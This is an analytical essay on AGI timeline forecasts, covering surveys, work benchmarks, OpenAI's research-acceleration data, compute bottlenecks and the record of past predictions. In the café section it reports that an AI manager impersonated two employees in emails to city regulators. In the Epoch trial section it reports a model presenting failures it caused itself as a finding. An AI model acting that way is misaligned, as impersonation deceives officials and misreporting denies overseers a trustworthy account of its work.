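An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able, or very nearly able, to do every occupation. But the forecast dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey, and even further apart in earlier surveys. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected people to have AI that was better at everything, including AI research, and then go several generations without putting it to use.

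No individual has to hold that strange view, because Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different random groups. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation. Random groups of that size should still give similar answers to equivalent questions, so something in the questions must have caused the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities.

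One possible reason for the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who expected a disaster would give later dates for full automation. But they would have to be extremely pessimistic for this to explain the whole gap. A straight line between the 2023 figures gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2037, when full automation has a 10% chance. If the risk of disaster accounted for all of that difference, respondents would have to expect a two-thirds chance that a disaster would derail AI within 14 years.

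The earlier questions may also have put people in a different frame of mind. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

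That might have made their answers more thoughtful, but the jobs they named don't inspire confidence. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Three years later, AI has advanced furthest in programming and mathematics.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. They could have thought that physical work counted for occupations but not for tasks, or that "full automation" meant machines actually replacing everyone. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake in their report on AI forecasts. They describe full automation in this survey as requiring "economic deployment", although the instructions tell respondents to ignore adoption. Some researchers filling in a long questionnaire probably made the same mistake.

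Question order and the misreadings together seem a better explanation than disasters. Both are also reasons to think 2116 is a poor estimate of when AI will be able to do everything people do. The HLMI date is closer to what the definition describes, but after three years of rapid progress it isn't much of a guide to whether human-level AI will arrive by 2035.

### Forecasts that assume nothing goes wrong

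The HLMI dates also depend on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which respondents had to make. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) points out that the same condition applies to the 2016 and 2022 dates. So the survey shows when researchers thought HLMI would become feasible if research continued without such disruption. Chalmers's timing premise is similarly conditional, since it is about what will happen if there are no defeaters.

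A forecast that allows for disasters has to be later than one that assumes none. Suppose researchers are right that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 if no disaster delays it, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that delays it beyond 2047. The overall chance by 2047 is then 40%, so the median date is some years later.

The survey's condition is narrower than Chalmers's clause about defeaters. It clearly covers a war or pandemic that stopped scientific research, but it may not cover a ban on advanced AI, since most of science would continue. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a chip shortage was a major disruption. The AI Impacts questions about individual tasks go a little further. They count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could automate it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. A laboratory's unwillingness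 to do that final work therefore doesn't affect the answer, but a ban ten years earlier still could, by preventing the laboratory from getting that far.

The AI Futures Project makes almost the opposite assumption, since it excludes deliberate slowdowns from its forecasts but includes the possibility of wars and other accidents. Ord attaches neither condition to his median of 2038.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

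The most recent large group forecast comes from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys this panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters, along with members of the public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before AI's mathematical results that autumn.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

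1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

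The institute didn't report a figure for 2035, but its other figures imply a chance below about 20%. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, and an 80% chance that it does, which gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039. The same adjustment moves the median to about 2057. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 crosses 62.5% in about that year. These calculations are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

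The experts' date of 2050 also depends on a different condition from Chalmers's. He leaves out futures in which something stops people from using their abilities. The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, so it also leaves out futures in which people work on AGI undisturbed and find it too hard. Chalmers would count those futures against an early date.

Panellists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would actually exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the experts will argue about it until 2045 should therefore answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its post *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out that it had presented this kind of answer as an ordinary probability.

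The definition is also demanding. AI could outperform nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer and still not meet it because of a single occupation. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, but only a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them apparently expect AI to transform the world before it counts as AGI by the institute's definition.

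Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, give a far earlier date. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's forecasts for AGI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. Metaculus has a weaker and a stronger version of AGI, each listing the abilities a system must demonstrate, and the forecast is that early even for versions that require robotics.

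Passing a fixed list of tests is easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job, so the difference in definitions probably explains a good part of the 17-year gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters. It is hard to say how much, because the two forecasts also come from different people.

### Whether human-level AI already exists

If the bar is low enough, human-level AI has already arrived. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI systems should already count as AGI. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, set the bar a bit higher but agreed that the question had become debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from a distance but enter so gradually that they can't say at which step they entered it. In the same way, the term "AGI" is useful for planning from a distance but much less useful when AI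 is close to the threshold.

Chalmers sets a lower bar than most forecasters do. His "AI" must be at least as intelligent as an average human, while the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with someone better than nine in ten professionals. The 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that could do almost all, rather than all, economically relevant tasks, but it still compared them with the median person paid to do each one. That is a higher bar than Chalmers's because the average person would do badly at most jobs that other people have trained for.

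Whether today's systems meet Chalmers's bar depends on how we combine their strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an AI beats the average person at 95 of 100 intellectual tasks and loses at the other five. It is well above human level if intelligence is a kind of average, but falls short if an AI has to match the average person at every task.

The second standard is too strict a reading of Chalmers's definition. Hardly any human would meet it, because nearly everyone is below average at something, such as arithmetic, spelling or remembering faces. Chalmers also assumed that a single measure could rank any two systems, which suggests an overall score. On that reading, there is a good case that his "AI" already exists. In June 2026 he said that current systems are at least as good as an average human at "all kinds of things", which fits this view well, although he did not say that they had reached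 human level.

The best reason to doubt that an AI that wins at 95 tasks has reached human level is that some abilities matter much more than others. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, including how a system is disposed to behave in situations it hasn't yet met, such as six months in an unfamiliar job. An average person would learn a great deal in that time, and Patel complains that current models wouldn't. If this kind of learning has a large weight in the overall score, the AI could still fall below the average human. Chalmers didn't say how to weight different abilities, so his definition doesn't settle whether such an AI is human-level.

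Whether AI has reached human level is easier to settle under the stricter definition, which requires a system to be as capable as a person across the whole range of intellectual work. An AI that can't learn a job the way a person can does not yet meet that definition, however good it is at mathematics.

If Chalmers's "AI" already exists, his timing premise is true, and the uncertainty is about his second premise, that AI+, which surpasses the most intelligent human, will follow within decades. The AI that Lifland and colleagues expect around 2028 would arguably qualify as AI+, because no single person matches the top experts in virtually every field. They and Erdil would then disagree about whether Chalmers's second step takes a couple of years or closer to fifteen, both within the fifty years Chalmers allowed.

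## Whether success on well-specified tasks carries over to whole jobs and research

AI is already very good at work that comes with clear instructions and a quick way to check the result. The main factual disagreement between people who expect human-level AI around 2028 and people who expect it around 2040 is how soon AI will be as good at work that lacks both.

The clearest examples of well-specified tasks come from software. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an AI has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones. The job can be very large, but nobody has to decide what the program should do or when it is good enough.

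By contrast, a manager might ask a new employee to find out why sales have fallen in Germany. The employee has to work out which figures to trust, whom to ask, and whether the real problem is somewhere else. It could take months to learn whether the explanation was right, and the company may never find out.

Unclear goals and slow feedback are separate difficulties, and AI seems to cope better with slow feedback. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, players know what counts as winning, but a bad early choice may not hurt them until much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting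 of a sequel that came out this year, so the models aren't just remembering advice about the old game. The models did worse on a complex board game that Epoch chose to test learning from experience, and the July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI struggled to learn from its own attempts.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) thinks Anthropic's newest model "almost" qualifies as AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. But he points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

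### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, directly tested whether AI could do his job by giving it tasks from his own work. AI failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch then expanded the trial. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the work against the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

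Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A human beginner could easily set the limit wrong too, but the more serious mistake was not investigating whether the experiment itself had caused such a strange result. No automatic check would have caught that mistake.

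*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round, which Epoch published in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Those benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in real work and that Fable 5.2 has more of.

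In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That could be a serious handicap on long projects, which require judging work well enough to know what to improve.

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's didn't rise at all. With only about a dozen tasks, both results could be largely due to chance. The averages may also understate progress, because Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, after Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks as AI masters them keeps the trial difficult, but the average could then stay below 100% long after AI had taken over much of the original work.

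### Projects that last for weeks

*AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has four projects in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Each represents several weeks of work. The AI works through the weeks in order and produces 91 spreadsheets, presentations, memos and other documents in all. It has to find the information it needs in thousands of files, including emails, meeting transcripts and chat messages.

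When a benchmark of knowledge work launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of them, no model met half the criteria.

The 3% figure may understate how close AI is to success. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 85% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it will meet them all about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. So a modest improvement in quality could produce a sudden jump in the number of finished tasks. The 31 tasks on which every model missed at least half the criteria are stronger evidence of a large gap, though Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then.

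The Remote Labor Index, a bigger and more varied test, measures whether AI can complete online freelance projects from start to finish in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Fable 5 holds the record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% in the same July update.

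A sixfold rise in nine months can't continue for long, because the share of projects completed can't exceed 100%. It makes more sense to project the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If the odds kept growing at the same pace, AI would complete half the projects by about March 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. But two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. Even a score of 90% wouldn't prove that AI could do an employee's job, because freelance clients usually say what they want and judge the result once.

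Low scores on other new benchmarks are harder to interpret. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI on valuable specialist work, including chip design, law, finance and AI research, and the best model scored 12%. It was designed to be difficult for the strongest models, so the score is little evidence of how those models compare with an ordinary professional.

### The café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco

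Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, lets them run real businesses. It began with a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the store for about a month. The model was told to make a profit and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic thought the model came close to success but failed in some curious ways.

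Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that six months later the AI was doing so well that the experiment had become a bit boring. After a year, he didn't think people could do much better than the AI. He has an interest in saying so, and a vending machine is one of the simplest businesses to run. But if he is right, AI went from failing at a small job to doing it about as well as a person within a year.

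The company has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both run by AI. The café opened in mid-April 2026. Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, was in charge of hiring and supplies, while human baristas made the coffee. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Its sales soon passed $5,700, but TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that it had less than $5,000 left of a starting budget of over $21,000.

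Those figures are weak evidence of whether Mona was a bad manager. Much of the money was spent on setting up the café, which a human manager would also have had to pay for, and Andon Labs had no similar café run by a human to compare it with.

Mona's mistakes are more informative. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

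These orders make sense to someone who knows what cafés usually buy but hasn't noticed what is in this one. A person standing in the kitchen would see that it had no stove. Some of Mona's trouble may therefore come from a lack of information about its surroundings rather than poor reasoning, and cameras and better records could partly fix that lack. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, which could get a human manager fired.

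The staff also caught some errors before they did damage. Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-maker, but a barista who explains why an order is absurd is doing part of a manager's job. To measure how well AI runs a business alone, Andon Labs would have to count these corrections as well as the money.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Much of the case for an early date depends on AI automating AI research. That research combines work a computer can check, such as fixing code, with decisions about what to investigate, and it may take months to learn whether those decisions were right.

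OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI can do. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Human direction is an important part of the definition. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

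The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished a task with no human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they began assigning more ambitious ones.

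Success also varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Writing code is supposed to be AI's strongest area, so the low figure suggests that code in a large company's working systems is much messier than a benchmark problem, even when a program can test it.

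OpenAI's measures of activity grew faster than its measures of success. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

It is harder to tell how much more research OpenAI gets done. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount rather than lose the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large effect, but it is small compared with the amount of work the agents do, which is three days for every human day.

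Figures for Anthropic show a similar gap. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) mentions that the company announced in early November that Claude had written over 90% of its new code. Yet the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.7. If writing code had been the main obstacle to faster progress, automating nine-tenths of it should have had a much bigger effect.

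The speed-up was still larger than the AI Futures Project had expected, but speeding up a research team is not the same as automating it. In October, Epoch AI answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

### Why more AI researchers might not help much

Even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, and a company could run a million copies, progress might speed up only modestly, because the copies would need computing power to test their ideas. A million copies sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

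Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for computers with many processors, shows how much this matters. If a fraction w of the time goes on waiting that nobody can shorten, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 30 of them waiting for experiments. If AI does the other 70 days of work ten times as fast, that work takes 7 days. The project then takes 37 days, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 30 days, so it goes 3.3 times as fast.

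| Time spent waiting | Other work twice as fast | Other work ten times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of time that AI companies lose this way. OpenAI names computing power as a limit on its progress. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the next week the computing power going to one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments to run than chips to run them on.

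Work that AI can't do limits the speedup too, just as waiting for chips does. OpenAI points out that as automation advances, the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort. Suppose that in the 100-day project, 10 days go on decisions that only people can make, in addition to the 30 days spent waiting for chips. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project takes 40 days, and the maximum speedup falls from 3.3 times to 2.5 times.

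Those who expect rapid acceleration reply that waiting time isn't fixed. A better researcher runs fewer useless experiments, finds mistakes before using any chips, and learns more from small tests. If better choices cut the 30 days of waiting to 15, the maximum speed-up doubles to 6.7. OpenAI's figures give this reply some support, because its agents do best at monitoring training runs, and stopping a faulty run early frees chips for other experiments.

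But the reply depends on the kind of judgement that AI showed least in Epoch's trial. GPT-6 Astra wasted 22% of the runs in its pilot experiment and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Thousands of copies making such mistakes would use up computing power faster than people do. There is also a limit to how much computing power good judgement can save if, as Erdil argues, many improvements work only in very large training runs.

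The bottleneck argument works better against a sudden explosion than against a date before 2035. Suppose human-level AI is 13 years away at today's pace of research, which would put it at the end of 2039. If research went twice as fast from now on, it would arrive in mid-2033. If 30% of research time is spent waiting, the overall speed-up can't exceed 3.3-fold, but doubling the pace only requires AI to do the rest of the work 3.5 times as fast. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the speed-up would arrive gradually and some of the progress comes from building more chips, which faster research does little to speed up. Even so, the 3.3-fold limit alone doesn't rule out human-level AI by 2035.

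### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful comparison is between how fast AI is improving at messy work and at well-specified work. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough version of it, because METR's method for calculating time horizons also works on them. If the two groups of tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, fitting METR's curve to the success rates gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months.

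METR's horizon on its own, tidier tasks had already passed 16 hours by mid-2026 and was doubling about every four months. On these figures, AI's horizon is at least seven times shorter on the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate. The gap is also widening slightly, because the horizon on those tasks doubles about every five months, but the calculation is too crude for a one-month difference to be reliable.

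Human-level AI could arrive by 2035 even if the gap never narrows. At one doubling every five months, a 2.2-hour horizon would reach a full working year in late 2030. On this trend, human-level AI would take until after 2035 only if AI improved at messy work much more slowly than it has this year, or if whole jobs were much harder than anything researchers now delegate. Somebody had already separated the tasks in OpenAI's figures from the rest of a project and described them to an agent, and doing that is a large part of the job.

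Epoch could test this by giving every new model the same open-ended tasks, including those that AI has already mastered, and having people grade the work without knowing who did it. If scores on planning research rise as fast as scores on data analysis, the case for an early date will be much stronger. If AI masters data analysis but its research plans barely improve for two years, Erdil's later date will be much more plausible.

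How often people have to intervene matters as much as the success rate. OpenAI could report interventions per successful task each quarter, alongside the success rate. It has already proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Surveys could measure something similar in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

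The bottleneck argument needs to be tested by experiment. A company could give several research teams the same amount of computing power, choose at random which teams get its newest agents, and compare what they achieve over six months. If the teams with better agents made only slightly more progress, computing power would be the main constraint. If they achieved several times as much with the same chips, better choices about how to use those chips would have shortened the waiting.

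Andon Labs is well placed to test whether AI can learn on the job. It could leave the same model in charge of a café for six months, give it nothing beyond its own notes, and count the mistakes staff have to correct each month. A competent new human manager would make far fewer in the sixth month than in the first.

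## How past forecasts have fared and how wide a forecast should be

Until somebody makes those measurements, anyone who plans around 2035 has to rely on forecasts. People have been forecasting human-level AI for about seventy years. For most of that time the best-known forecasts were too early, but in the last two years most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The four dates that Chalmers cited

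Chalmers contrasted his "within centuries" with four writers who had named years. Two of those years have passed, and two are close.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Main basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Neural networks and better components | Missed |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Growth in computing power | Four years left |
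| Yudkowsky (1996) | A singularity by 2021 | Computing speed compared with the brain's | Missed, and disowned long before |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI by 2029 or 2030 | Computing power per dollar, and brain emulation | Three or four years left |

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected a very large artificial neural network that would be good with language and would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. This fairly describes today's leading systems. He was much worse at dates, even for hardware. He wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, but desktop processors reached that speed only in 2000. He also thought $100 billion might pay to simulate every neuron in a brain at $10 each, but that covers only ten billion neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Still, he gave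 only better-than-even odds for when the machine would arrive, so a single miss isn't strong evidence that his judgement was poor.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because a friendly critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. His prediction is easier to satisfy than the other three, since it also covers computer networks that "wake up", people linked closely to computers, and biologically enhanced humans.

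Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong, which few forecasters do. He said hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept adding computing power by running more operations in parallel.

His essay also shows how little anyone knew about how much hardware it would take to match a human brain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the larger gap would take about 46 years longer to close.

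*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the short calculation behind Yudkowsky's date. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI does the work, each doubling makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky put the start date at 2021, when the trend in computing speed would match an estimate of the brain's processing power.

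The hardware half of this was roughly right. Erdil estimates that one NVIDIA H100 chip, released in 2022, matches one human brain. But human-level AI didn't arrive with it. Yudkowsky had given up the argument long before then, and his website describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete" (Yudkowsky). In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written in 2021, he argued that the date of AGI depends on three factors, including computing power and how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms, and that computing power is the only one anybody can extrapolate from a graph.

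Ray Kurzweil's prediction will soon be tested. He told Science Friday that he based most of his predictions on a chart of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. He thought it would take about a trillion calculations a second to do what people do, and expected the chart to reach that level in 2029. The latest machine on the chart performs 135 billion, after a 75-quadrillionfold improvement over 81 years, or one doubling every 17 months. At that rate, the remaining sevenfold gap should take about four more years to close.

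In an email that Marcus (2024) published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil confirmed that by 2029 he expected AI that could perform any cognitive task an educated human can, though matching the best poets might take longer. In September 2026 he still expected this around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. In 2010 he put the overall accuracy of his predictions at 86%, but some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

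All four writers relied heavily on hardware. Forecasters who use METR's time horizons instead extrapolate what AI can do. This is an improvement because the measurements reflect better algorithms as well as faster chips. But these forecasters still have to guess a threshold. The AI Futures Project has to guess what time horizon would be enough, just as Kurzweil had to guess how many calculations a second would be.

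### Whether AI is always twenty years away

Four famous predictions are a poor sample, because people tend to remember the boldest ones. Broader reviews also find a lot of early optimism. Open Philanthropy (2016), a research and grant-making organisation, found that most of the first AI researchers expected to solve the main problems within a matter of years. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", a forecast that can't be scored because it gives no year.

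Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* collected 95 dated predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. That distance is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to be interesting and far enough away that few people will check. The study also became known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it shouldn't count against experts.

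The economist John Quiggin makes the same complaint jokingly in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), which reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He writes that superhuman AI is 20 years away, "like fusion power". The joke suits the field's first fifty years better than its last ten. Kurzweil's date was 24 years away when Quiggin first reviewed the book and is now three years away.

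In other forecasts, the expected wait has shrunk by more than the time that has passed. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, an early forecast meant 10 to 20 years and a late one meant more than 30, whereas many people known for late forecasts now say 10 or 20. If forecasters were just repeating a comfortable number, their predicted dates would get a year later every year. The forecasters could still be wrong, since a whole field can get carried away at once.

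### Forecasters who were too slow

If the most careful forecasts from just before the recent boom were wrong, they were wrong in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute, reports that the forecasters made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In one question, they estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by certain dates.

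| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the superforecasters' first two figures gives about a 6% chance by 2035. The groups were small, with around 30 superforecasters, 12 to 15 experts, and only five experts on AI.

Their answers also depended a lot on the question. For a system that could pass four specific tests, including a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, the superforecasters' median date was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of them gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AGI, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. That is lower than the 20.5% the superforecasters had given Bostrom's announcement by 2050. The survey's definition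 was more demanding and respondents weren't rewarded for accuracy, but a gap this size suggests they didn't hold very firm views about the date.

Nobody can call the 1% forecast wrong yet, because 2030 hasn't arrived. But superforecasters as a group have since moved to much earlier dates. In their 2022 forecasts, the median arrival year was about 2066, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. The comparable figure from the institute's 2026 panel was 2047, though that panel had different members and used a different definition of AGI.

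Todd has scored more recent forecasts on narrower questions whose answers are now known. In October 2026, he reviewed the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd said he had too, although his forecasts in the first two rows below were higher than most people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
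|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
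| Revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion a year in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion a year |

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also misread low scores. On a test where progress is steady in proportional terms, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a tiny score may be only a few doublings from a good one.

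Almost everyone missed the progress in mathematics. The AI researchers who expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 30 years, around 2054, were 28 years too late. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

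Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, and only by a little. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, which was one to three years away. If the three-year wait took three times as long, that AI would arrive at the end of 2033. But Todd's estimate is based on forecasts of a few months, and nobody knows whether it holds over several years.

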